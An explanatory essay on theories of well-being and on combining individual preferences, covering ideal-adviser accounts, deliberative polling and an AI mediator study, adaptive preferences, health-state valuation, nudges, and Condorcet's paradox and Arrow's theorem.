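In the 1980s the American philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want them to want. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The ideal version advises the actual person instead of choosing for himself. So if a man hates caviar but would love it if he were fully informed, Railton doesn't have to say that caviar is good for him, because his ideal adviser can see that he would not enjoy it as he is. Different people's advisers don't have to agree, because on Railton's account what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie is like.

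The Australian philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that when people say there is a reason to do something, they mean a reason for anyone in those circumstances. On his view, such reasons exist only if all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things to be done in those circumstances. By "fully rational" he meant having all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that form a coherent and unified whole. Smith thought that moral argument gives some grounds for hope that such people would agree, since it has often produced agreement. Slavery, for example, once had many educated defenders and now has almost none. He attributed much of the remaining disagreement to people who accept a tradition or religious authority without examining it.

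The history of slavery is real evidence that moral opinion can converge, but it does not show why it did. Economic change, war and political power helped to end slavery, and people who grew up after abolition absorbed the new view much as earlier generations had absorbed the old one. Smith needs the convergence to come from reasoning. Philosophers, who reason about these things more than most, do not seem to be converging quickly. Among those who took the 2020 survey and had also been in the target group for a similar one in 2009, the balance of opinion on most of the repeated questions shifted by less than two percentage points. (Well-being was not among those questions, and a stable balance can hide people switching in opposite directions.)

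David Sobel, in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999), challenged Smith's argument more directly. Two people who start with different desires can each learn every relevant fact, make their desires coherent, and still want different things. A resident who loves learning can build a consistent outlook in which comfort matters only because it gives people time to study, while a neighbour builds an equally consistent one in which study matters only because it leads to a comfortable life. Smith could add that one set of desires is more rational, but coherence alone doesn't show which, and to choose between them he would need the standard of value that his argument was meant to supply.

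Sobel and Connie Rosati also questioned whether a fully informed adviser is possible. To compare two lives, the adviser needs to know what each is like from the inside. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel gave the example of an Amish person who has little idea of the options outside the community. An adviser who has lived in a city cannot also know what it is like never to have known such a life. The adviser might live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but would then have to recover all the memories at once, and it is unclear whether anyone could judge soundly in that state. Rosati argued in 1995 that what people can appreciate also depends on their character. To feel the full appeal of both a monk's life and a stockbroker's, say, an adviser would need traits that the original person lacks. The more the adviser's character differs from the original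 person's, the less reason that person has to take the advice.

A defender of Railton can reply that people rarely need full information. Lonnie only has to know about dehydration, and residents choosing between a clinic and a park may only need to know how many people would use each. This seems right about advice. But the assumption of full information had made convergence plausible, and people who each learn just a few more facts can easily go on disagreeing.

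*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that a powerful AI system work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The system would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. If Sobel is right, there might be little for it to act on. Growing up together would make agreement more likely, but partly because people influence one another, and agreement reached that way is no sign that they have found the right answer.

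### The culture of honour

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias's *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008) looks for a real disagreement that better information would not remove. It uses the work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argued that white men in the American South are more willing than northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. In one experiment at the University of Michigan, an accomplice of the researchers bumped into male students in a corridor and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose far more in the insulted southerners than in the insulted northerners. In another experiment, the researchers sent employers letters from a fictitious job applicant who had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West sent warmer replies than those in the North. There was no such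 difference when the applicant's crime was stealing cars.

Doris and Plakias considered the usual ways of explaining disagreement away. Northerners and southerners do not seem to disagree about what happened in the corridor or the bar, neither side has an obvious interest to protect, and neither is clearly less rational. So they concluded that this is probably a disagreement about values that would persist under ideal conditions.

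Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser (2010) doubted that such data could settle the matter. Nisbett and Cohen traced the culture of honour to herders who lived where the law was weak and whose reputation for answering insults kept thieves away. A critic could therefore argue that northerners and southerners may share the principle that a man may protect his family, but disagree about what happens to men who back down. Doris and Plakias could reply that few southerners keep herds today and that students on the same campus face much the same risks. Even so, a rise in cortisol is not a moral judgement, and an employer can feel sorry for a killer without thinking he did right.

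Fraser and Hauser thought a better case of fundamental disagreement was a study of a rural Mayan community. Most people in Western samples judge harmful actions to be worse than equally harmful omissions, but members of this community did not. The same doubt arises here, because failing to act may do more damage in a small village that depends on mutual help. The two cases are also more about right and wrong than about well-being, although a man who thinks life without honour is not worth living disagrees with his neighbours about both. The evidence makes fundamental disagreement plausible, but to establish it researchers would have to correct people's factual beliefs and see what they still disagreed about.

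### What happens when people get facts and talk

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, designed the deliberative poll to do something like this. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, bring them together in small groups with moderators, let them question experts and then repeat the survey. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive*, writes that people in a deliberation are asked to meet as moral equals, exchange reasons, consider evidence and stay open to changing their minds. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, say the hope is to bring people's opinions closer to those they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. This applies Railton's idea to public policy, in a reduced form that fits into a few days.

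In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues ran America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had most divided them. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became much less keen on some expensive programmes, such as giving every newborn a government bond. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. A control group who answered the same questions at home changed much less, so news events can't explain the result.

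These large changes of opinion were about policies, and in Stevenson's terms they may reflect changes in belief with no change in attitude. A Republican who learns what mass removals would cost, or meets a Democrat who is less extreme than expected, can stop supporting the policy and keep the same view of what makes a life or a country good. The weekend therefore shows that some political disagreement comes from ignorance and mistrust, but it provides little evidence that people came to agree about values.

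Participation in a deliberative poll is voluntary, and people who give up a long weekend to discuss politics with strangers are probably more curious and patient than those who stay at home. A control group can show how the weekend affected those who came, but not how it would have affected those who refused. When the researchers followed up about a year later, participants differed from the control group in how they voted and how engaged they were with politics. Most such experiments have a weaker follow-up, but this one doesn't show whether participants would keep their new opinions for many years among friends who had never changed theirs.

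Group discussion might also change minds for bad reasons. Luskin and colleagues describe three worries: that group members drift towards one another, that the group moves to an extreme, and that the better-off members pull everyone towards their own views. They examined 21 deliberative polls and found that none of these effects was strong or routine. Those polls had trained moderators and balanced materials, so the finding is much less reassuring about ordinary public meetings. Organisers also decide what people discuss. Democracy Journal's *can we deliberate please* reports that Fishkin and his colleagues assembled liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals for a deliberative poll on democratic reform. Participants could change their minds about the options, but other people had chosen most of them.

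Discussion may also help in another way, even if people still prefer different things. Suppose residents come to see the district's choice as one about how much to spend, with the options on a line from the park (cheapest) through the school to the clinic (most expensive). A resident's preference ordering is single-peaked on this line if options get worse for them the further they lie from their favourite in either direction. Someone who most wants the park then ranks the school second and the clinic last, so an ordering of park, clinic, school does not fit the line. If everyone's ordering fits, majority voting cannot produce a cycle in which each option loses to another.

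List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) compared participants' orderings before and after deliberative polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, and found that they came closer to being single-peaked. The effect was larger on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. List and colleagues report that greater agreement about which option was best did not fully explain the effect. Residents who want the park and residents who want the clinic may therefore disagree as much after a discussion as before it, but share a view of what they are disagreeing about. This helps a council that has to hold a vote. However, sharing a view doesn't make it more likely to be right, since residents who agree to treat the choice as a matter of cost may have stopped thinking about what children would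 learn.

Later theoretical work casts some doubt on the finding. Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy (2021) ran computer simulations of group deliberation. According to poliscidata's *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom*, the simulated groups reached orderings that were single-plateaued but not necessarily single-peaked, so members could have several adjacent, equally good favourites on the line. The results depend on assumptions about how people respond to one another, so they cannot overturn what List and colleagues observed in real groups. They suggest, however, that deliberation may not produce single-peaked orderings by itself, and that briefing materials or moderators might account for some of the effect.

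### A machine as mediator

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI system, the Habermas Machine, could help groups find common ground. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, reports the tests, which involved more than 5,000 participants in the United Kingdom. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

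Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. Other participants acted as the mediators, so the comparison does not show that the machine would beat a professional. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. On a question that split people evenly, that is roughly equivalent to four people in a hundred changing sides. The researchers also found that the revised statements included the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's view.

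People can endorse a statement without changing their minds, and neither endorsing it nor changing their minds requires them to agree on values. A skilful writer can often win support by leaving out whatever people disagree about. Every resident of the district might endorse a statement that it should look after both its sick and its children, and the council would still not know which building to pay for. The rise of eight points is better evidence because it concerns people's positions on the question itself. But the researchers measured it at the end of the exercise, among people who had signed up to take part. It is unknown whether the rise would last, or whether it would occur among people who distrust the process.

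Andrew Konya and colleagues used similar methods outside the laboratory in 2024, during the war in Gaza. They worked with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, using language models and repeated rounds of voting to find statements that both sides could support. They produced a set of joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side endorsed. That much agreement is impressive during a war, but all the participants already worked for peace, and people who see no value in living alongside the other side did not take part.

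## Should people be the judges of how well their own lives go?

If residents still disagree about health and learning after a weekend of discussion, the council could let each of them judge their own life. One reason is that a person's opinion might settle what is good for them, or at least be the best evidence anyone has. Another is that officials might owe that opinion respect even when it is mistaken. An essay from the Happier Lives Institute rejects the idea that people decide what makes their lives go well, and points out that few theories of well-being imply it. If hedonism is true, for example, pleasure benefits even someone who sincerely thinks it worthless.

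### Pragmatic subjectivism

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius appeal mainly to respect. They hold that, whichever theory of well-being is true, a government trying to improve people's well-being should promote what those people value for their own lives, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for followers of Aristotle. They call this view pragmatic subjectivism because it makes policy subjective in practice without claiming that well-being itself is. As Kwarciński (2019) explains in *On the Importance of the Philosophy of Well-being*, they object that a government acting on a subjective theory would have to tell its Aristotelian and Thomist Catholic citizens that they were wrong about their own good.

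Haybron and Tiberius want officials to go by "personal welfare values", meaning what people see as making their own lives good, rather than mere preferences. Preferences shift easily and can conflict with what a person cares about. A resident may value her friendships above almost everything and still take overtime whenever her employer offers it. Someone who watched only her choices would conclude that she wanted more work. She may also value the survival of tigers, but a reserve on another continent would not make her own life go better, so a policy for her well-being should leave that value out.

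Officials don't have to go along with every error. Haybron and Tiberius count a policy as justified if its beneficiaries would consent to it when moderately well informed and reflective. This standard requires much less information than the full information Railton asked for, and the council could often provide it, for example by telling residents that the land for their park is poisoned. Kwarciński asks whether the consent must be actual or can be hypothetical. The difference matters because, if hypothetical consent is enough, officials can easily assume that people would agree.

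### Can policy do without a theory of well-being?

In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch argues that nobody can give useful advice on well-being without relying on some theory of what it is. Haybron and Tiberius point out that most people value health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering, and that all the major theories favour these things in practice. Hersch replies that if policy keeps to such goods, officials would get the same advice from any of the theories, so their pragmatic subjectivism adds nothing. It would be useful only where the theories conflict, and he thinks it fails there.

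To apply Haybron and Tiberius's proposal, officials have to separate people's welfare values from their other values, which seems hard to do without some idea of what well-being is. Haybron and Tiberius leave this problem for another occasion. The survey by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues suggests that the problem is large, because parents who were asked about their own lives gave enormous weight to their children's health. A desire theorist might count a child's recovery itself as a gain in the parent's well-being, while a hedonist would count only the parent's relief.

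Hersch also asks how anyone could know that people's values are a good guide to their well-being. Haybron and Tiberius say that people tend not to be radically mistaken about their well-being. But nobody can tell how often people's values are mistaken without a standard to check them against, and the obvious standard is a theory of well-being. If officials trust those values in every case, they in effect assume that well-being is subjective and rule out the possibility that someone who values avoiding medical treatment is mistaken.

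This is a good objection to the claim about evidence, but Haybron and Tiberius could give up that claim and keep their conclusion. Hersch himself notes that much of their case rests on deference to citizens. Someone who cooks a birthday dinner for a friend will make the food the friend likes without first checking that the friend has good taste. Officials who defer to residents for a similar reason don't need to show that residents are usually right. They would still have to separate welfare values from other values, but they could leave most of that to residents by asking them what matters for their own lives and accepting that people draw the boundary in different places.

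Kwarciński also objects that pragmatic subjectivism is itself a substantive theory on which well-being depends on a person's values. This seems wrong, because a doctor can accept a patient's refusal of surgery without thinking that the refusal is good for the patient. Kwarciński is more persuasive about the difficulty of finding out what people value. Haybron and Tiberius suggest that officials use their intuition and surveys of happiness and life satisfaction. But it is a lot to expect officials to intuit people's values, and a resident who rates her life 7 out of 10 has not told the council what she cares about. Haybron and Tiberius also concede that there will often be no single correct account of what a person truly values.

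Hersch proposes relying on theories of well-being as evenly as possible. For policy purposes, he defines well-being as "endorsed veridical experiences", meaning real events that a person experiences and approves of. He takes experience from hedonism and similar theories, approval from desire theories and real occurrence from objective-list theories. He compares this to finding a sport for three friends to watch. One loves basketball because it has a ball, another loves tennis because the players don't touch each other, and the third loves relay races because they are a team event, so they settle on volleyball.

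The comparison also shows a weakness in Hersch's account, since all three friends might find volleyball dull. The account excludes anything that fails even one of the three conditions. Hersch accepts, for instance, that a researcher whose work leads to a cure gains nothing from it if she never finds out. Many desire theorists and list theorists would say that the cure is what made her life a success. In a case like this, the account gives the hedonist's answer rather than a compromise.

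People who hold conflicting theories of well-being may still agree about most of what a government does. In *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, Hersch imagines someone who wants to buy her spouse a birthday present but finds looking for one miserable. A desire theorist thinks that buying it is good for her and a hedonist may think it is bad, but no liberal government has a policy on presents to spouses. They still disagree about some policies. If most people have no wish to spend time outdoors, a desire theorist may call national parks a waste of money, while a list theorist calls them a good investment.

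Alexandrova (2017), in *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, also thinks that much of the philosophical debate is too abstract to matter to people who measure well-being. But she says they cannot avoid value judgements, since even choosing which emotions to record assumes something about which ones matter. She recommends working out what well-being is for particular people in particular circumstances. Hersch agrees that a health minister may need no more than that. But whoever divides a whole budget between health, education and defence has to compare their effects on overall well-being. The council choosing between a clinic, a school and a park has to make the same kind of comparison, and pragmatic subjectivism is most useful as a reason why the residents should be the ones to judge how health and learning compare.

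### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in the early 1980s to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form because of what is available to them, usually without noticing. If preferences are all that matter, the fox loses nothing when somebody fences off the vine, because he doesn't want the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for the fence.

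Elster thought such preferences were irrational, and he contrasted them with deliberate efforts to change one's own desires. But even unplanned adaptation can be sensible. A runner whose knees give out may come to love swimming, and would gain nothing from continuing to long for marathons. So adaptation to circumstances isn't enough to discredit a preference.

Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen were concerned with people who have adapted to severe deprivation. Nussbaum described women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as bad and changeable. Their discontent then rose sharply. If satisfaction were the only measure of how well their lives were going, we would have to conclude that the programme had made them worse off,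 which is very hard to accept.

Sen's best-known example comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. He later pointed out that people in the state of Kerala reported more illness than people in Bihar, who were much poorer and died younger.

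Later research in India gives this idea only partial support. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that richer Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, even though poorer people die earlier. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, tested the idea using national surveys and found that disadvantaged people generally reported more ill health, as one would expect if their reports were roughly right. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with their own diagnostic test results. The reports greatly understated how common high blood pressure and lung disease were, although research elsewhere has found that people's ratings of their overall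 health predict mortality well.

Little of this evidence is about preferences. A man who doesn't know he has high blood pressure lacks a fact that a clinic could tell him. A widow who calls her health good may mean it is no worse than that of the other widows she knows. Neither has said they would turn down better health. The evidence shows that officials shouldn't allocate doctors by complaints alone, but it doesn't show that poor people have the wrong values.

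The philosopher Serene Khader thinks that outsiders are too quick to find adaptive preferences among the poor. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she reserves the term for preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that people might be persuaded to change after scrutinising them and experiencing better conditions. She does not treat people with such preferences as irrational or lacking autonomy.

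Khader describes several ways outsiders misjudge other people's lives. They may assume that a person prefers what she chose when she is only making the best of a bad situation. They may overlook that a person has to give up one good to keep another. In Khader's example, a woman risks HIV infection because insisting on a condom would anger her husband, and she depends on him for income and physical safety. She thinks her health matters, and a lecture on self-respect wouldn't help her, though money of her own might. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

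Khader therefore wants aid workers to begin with a vague idea of flourishing and fill it in by deliberating with the people they hope to help. This is a good safeguard against all of these mistakes, but it works only if those people want to flourish. Khader admits that some don't, and that they are the difficult cases for her. The reviewer also doubts her argument that adaptive preferences leave autonomy intact. He or she thinks Khader infers this partly from the harm done by telling people to abandon their culture, and that telling someone they lack autonomy could be harmful even if it were true.

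Officials can sometimes avoid the issue by separating what is good for a person from what others owe them. The women in Andhra Pradesh may have been right that they had good marriages and close friends, and that they would gain little by brooding over the water. The state would still have owed them clean water, however patient they were. Nussbaum also warned against what she called "Platonism", the view that people's desires are basically irrelevant because they are unreliable. People's reports about their own lives can be an excellent guide to which friendships, beliefs and customs the state should leave alone, even when they are a poor guide to what it should provide.

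### Who should say how bad an illness is?

Health economists have to decide whose judgement to use when they measure how bad an illness is. In one common method, the time trade-off, respondents imagine living with a condition for ten years and then dying, and say how many years in full health would be just as good. If a respondent says eight, the condition gets a weight of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, and ten years with it count as eight quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

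The calculation assumes that people give up years only because of how bad the condition is. A father determined to see his youngest child grow up may refuse to give up any years, however much pain he would be in. His answer would produce a weight of 1, as if the condition did him no harm.

Patients and the public often value the same health state differently. In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance reported that members of the public gave life on kidney dialysis a weight of 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it 0.56. A cure that replaced ten years on dialysis with ten healthy years would therefore be worth 6.1 QALYs (10 − 3.9) by the public's weight, but only 4.4 by the patients'. If the alternative to dialysis is death, ten years on dialysis are worth 3.9 QALYs by the public's weight and 5.6 by the patients'. The patients' higher weight thus strengthens the case for keeping them alive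 but weakens the case for curing them.

The difference isn't this large for every condition. A meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues (2006) found no significant overall difference between patients' and the public's valuations, and one by Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010) found that patients' time trade-off weights were slightly higher. People also adapt better to some conditions than to others. The economist Paul Dolan has argued that public valuations give too much weight to difficulty in walking, which people largely get used to, and too little to depression, which they don't.

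Patients may value life with their condition more highly than other people do because they know more about it. Someone who imagines dialysis thinks of needles and machines, and forgets that patients also have meals with their families and watch football. Or patients may have lowered their standards. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) studied colostomies, in which surgeons divert the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. They found that people whose colostomy had been reversed would give up more years of life to avoid having one than current patients would. Both groups had first-hand experience, which suggests that knowledge isn't the whole explanation. The former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or the current ones may be making the best of what they have, and we can't tell which from the valuations alone.

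Many health agencies, including the one that advises the National Health Service in England, have used the public's valuations of health states. The usual argument is that the public pays for the service and that anyone might one day need it. That is a fair argument about who should decide how to spend the money, but it doesn't show that healthy people know what living on dialysis is like.

### Disability weights and the disability paradox

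The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, also relies mainly on the general public. Its disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, the reverse of QALY weights. In the 1990s the researchers took these weights from small panels of health professionals. For the 2010 version, Joshua Salomon and colleagues instead surveyed 30,230 people. They interviewed some at home in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania, and others by telephone in the United States. More than half answered an open internet survey.

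Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different conditions and said which was healthier. The more respondents agreed, the further apart the researchers placed the two conditions. This gave the relative positions of 220 conditions but not their distance from full health or death. To find that distance, the researchers asked internet respondents to compare health programmes. If someone thinks that preventing 1,000 rapid deaths does as much for health as preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong condition, they are treating each case as a fifth as bad as a death, which gives the condition a weight of 0.2.

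The results were similar across very different countries, although Bangladesh stood out somewhat, but they depended heavily on the method and the wording. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 under the old panels to about 0.2. The weight for complete deafness rose from 0.033 in the 2010 study to 0.215 in the 2013 version, after the researchers rewrote the description to mention trouble communicating and the worry and loneliness that often result. A respondent who reads that deaf people are often lonely has learned the researchers' view of what deafness does to a life, a view that many deaf people who live among other users of sign language would say is wrong.

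In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published a finding they called the "disability paradox". They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would expect such lives to go badly. The interviewees tended to attribute a good life to good relationships and a balance between body, mind and spirit. Those who said their lives were going badly often mentioned pain, exhaustion or loss of control over their bodies. Since everyone in the study had a disability, it can't show whether they would have rated their lives higher without one.

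In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability doesn't by itself make a person worse off. She calls it a "mere difference", comparable to being gay. Disability can close off some goods and open up others, and it can be very bad for a particular person, especially where others treat disabled people badly. Her main evidence is the testimony of disabled people who value their disabilities and would not want a cure. Critics dismiss this testimony as adaptive preference. Barnes replies that they would not explain the testimony this way unless they already believed that disability was bad, which is the point in dispute. People once explained away the contentment of gay people in much the same way.

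Barnes is right that adaptation can't be the default explanation, and Khader's warning about mistaking difference for deprivation applies too. But people's testimony that their lives are good doesn't show that disability makes those lives no worse. On average, the dialysis patients in the 1978 study would have given up more than four years in ten for full health. That counts against any claim that kidney failure is neutral, though Barnes makes no such claim about illness in general. Equivalent evidence for her view would come from people who have lived with and without a disability, have good support, and would give up nothing to be rid of it. Some people fit that description, but many others would welcome a cure.

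Critics also argue that if disability were neutral, causing it would be no worse than curing it. Barnes answers that it is wrong to change someone's body drastically without their consent, and that adjusting to such a change is hard even when the new life is as good as the old one. Her answer is convincing for adults, but less so for newborns, who have no settled life to disrupt.

The Global Burden of Disease researchers could accept much of what Barnes says, because they claim to measure lost health, not lost well-being. A deaf person can be less healthy by their measure than a hearing neighbour and still have just as good a life. But health ministries use their totals to decide what is worth preventing, and a ministry that treats every loss of health as a loss of well-being rejects Barnes's view.

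### Nudges and people's own judgement

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that officials could make people better off, "as judged by themselves", by arranging choices without forcing anyone. A cafeteria manager who knows that customers tend to take the first dessert they see can put the fruit before the cake, and anyone who wants cake can still have it. Thaler and Sunstein call this libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because it steers people for their own good, and libertarian because it leaves all the options open.

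A policy can be harmful even if it leaves every option open. Hersch mentions an example from Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, in which a government uses subliminal messages to make people brush their teeth more often. Nobody loses an option, and most people want healthy teeth, but the messages seem more sinister than a bowl of fruit by the till. People who don't know that someone is influencing them can't object.

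Thaler and Sunstein's standard works best when people have already said what they want. Thaler often told a story about dinner guests who were filling up on cashew nuts and thanked him for taking the bowl away. With Shlomo Benartzi, he also designed a pension plan in which workers agree in advance to save part of each future pay rise. At the first company to try it, 78% of the workers offered the plan joined, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in a little over three years. Their choice to join is decent evidence that they wanted to save more. The fact that most of them stayed in is weaker evidence, because the plan was designed to take advantage of inertia.

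The economist Robert Sugden objects that people often have no settled judgement for a nudge to serve. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit comes first. Thaler and Sunstein treat this as a sign of error, and ask what the customer would choose with complete information, unlimited powers of thought and no lack of self-control. Sugden, writing with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, asks why even then the customer would have to prefer the same dessert whatever the order. He already knows that cake is fattening and tastes good. Seeing it makes him want it more, which need not be a mistake. If his preference depends on what he sees first, correcting his reasoning will not reveal another preference that is independent of the order.

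Sunstein has conceded that "as judged by themselves" may not give a single answer when people have no prior preference, or would be content afterwards with whatever they were steered towards. But he replies that nudges often help people get something they clearly want already, as a satellite navigation system does, and that many people admit to problems of self-control and would like help.

Sugden's point also applies to the health valuations. A person may dread a colostomy before having one, find it tolerable while living with it, and dread it again after surgeons reverse it. All three judgements are the person's own, so a health service that wants to defer to the person has to pick one. Sugden would give people as many opportunities as possible and let them choose, even if their choices are inconsistent. That is good advice about what to stock in the cafeteria, but the manager still has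 to put something first. If customers have no settled view, she needs some other reason for her choice, such as their health or the cafeteria's profits, and they may not share that reason.

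## Can individual rankings be combined into one ranking for society?

Even if the council accepts each resident's own judgement about the clinic, the school and the park, it can build only one of them. It has to get from many preference orderings to a single decision, and majority voting is the obvious way to do it. Suppose that three residents rank the options like this:

- Ana: clinic, school, park
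- Ben: school, park, clinic
- Cleo: park, clinic, school

Ana and Cleo prefer the clinic to the school, so the clinic beats the school by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer the school to the park, so the school beats the park. But Ben and Cleo prefer the park to the clinic, so the park beats the clinic, and the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this paradox in 1785.

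Each of the three residents has a coherent ordering, and the problem arises only when the council combines them. Whichever building it chooses, two of the three residents prefer the same alternative. If the council votes first between the clinic and the school, then between the winner and the park, the park wins. If it starts with the school and the park, the clinic wins, and if it starts with the park and the clinic, the school wins. An official who sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner without changing anybody's mind.

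### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda studied particular voting methods. Kenneth Arrow, who was still a graduate student in economics when he took up the problem around 1950, instead wrote down some properties that any acceptable method should have and asked which methods have all of them. A method, in his sense, takes one preference ordering from each person and returns one ordering for society. Let x Pᵢ y mean that person i prefers x to y, x P y that society ranks x above y, and x R y that society ranks x at least as high as y. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five conditions:

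- Unrestricted domain: the method gives a result whatever orderings people have. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations.
- Social ordering: the result is complete (for any x and y, x R y or y R x) and transitive (if x R y and y R z, then x R z), so it never contains a cycle.
- Weak Pareto principle: if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y.
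- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everyone ranks x against y in the same way in two combinations of orderings, society ranks x against y in the same way in both. Whether society puts the clinic above the school can't depend on where anyone puts the park.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person d such that x P y whenever x P_d y, for every x and y and every combination of orderings.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Majority voting between pairs meets all of them except social ordering, which it fails in cases like the district's. Economists were surprised that every other method must also fail at least one condition, because each condition seems so modest on its own.

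The proof is about decisive groups. A group is decisive for x over y if society ranks x above y whenever all the group's members do, whatever anyone else thinks. Suppose some group has a weaker power over only one pair, so that society ranks the clinic above the school when all the members prefer the clinic and everyone else prefers the school. Now imagine that the members rank the clinic first, the school second and the park third, while everyone else ranks the school above both the clinic and the park.

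1. Society ranks the clinic above the school, because the group gets its way on that pair.
2. Society ranks the school above the park, because everyone does.
3. Society therefore ranks the clinic above the park, because its ordering is transitive.

The example leaves open how the outsiders rank the clinic against the park, and they might all prefer the park. By independence, only people's rankings of those two can affect how society ranks them. So society must put the clinic above the park whenever the group does, which makes the group decisive for that pair. If the members instead rank park, clinic, school, and everyone else puts both the park and the school above the clinic, the same reasoning makes the group decisive for the park over the school. Similar examples cover the remaining pairs. *Arrow's impossibility result* gives this part of the proof in full and compares it to contagion,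 since power over one pair spreads to all the others.

The other half of the proof shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. The lecture notes *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2011) divide such a group in two. Suppose one part has Ana's ordering, the other part has Ben's, and everyone outside the group has Cleo's. The whole group prefers the school to the park, so society does too. If society also ranks the clinic above the park, it agrees with the people who have Ana's ordering, while everyone else prefers the park. By independence and contagion, those people are decisive for every pair. If society does not rank the clinic above the park, it must rank the school above the clinic, because it ranks the school above the park. Only the people with Ben's ordering prefer the school to the clinic, so they are decisive by the same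 reasoning. The whole population is decisive by the Pareto principle, so starting there and repeating the step eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

The three orderings used here are the ones that produced the cycle. Livson and Prokopenko's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) makes this connection between the theorem and the paradox exact. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), D'Antoni had already proved that Arrow's theorem generalises the paradox when nobody is indifferent between options, and Livson and Prokopenko extended the proof to cover ties.

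The most suspect step is contagion, which implies that a group that can get its way over one pair of options can get its way over any pair, however different the stakes. The economist Robert Pollak gave the example of jurors who can elect Smith rather than Jones as foreman over the others' objections. If the method treats all pairs alike, the same jurors can convict the defendant in the same way. Anyone who thinks a conviction should need more support than the choice of a foreman has reason to doubt at least one of the conditions that lead to this result.

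### What it costs to give up a condition

Dropping the Pareto principle hardly helps. Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, cite a result by Murakami and Wilson that if the other conditions hold and society could still rank any option above any other, there is either a dictator or an "inverse dictator", whose preferences society always reverses. The conditions left to relax are those on the domain, the social ordering and independence.

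Restricting the domain works well when people's orderings are single-peaked, for example along a line from the cheapest building to the most expensive. Cleo's ordering doesn't fit that line, because she ranks the school last and it is in the middle. If she ranked the school above the clinic, the school would beat both of the others by two votes to one, and the park would beat the clinic. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked orderings, majority voting always gives an ordering, and the winner is the median voter's favourite. With Cleo's new ranking, the median voter is Ben, whose favourite is the school.

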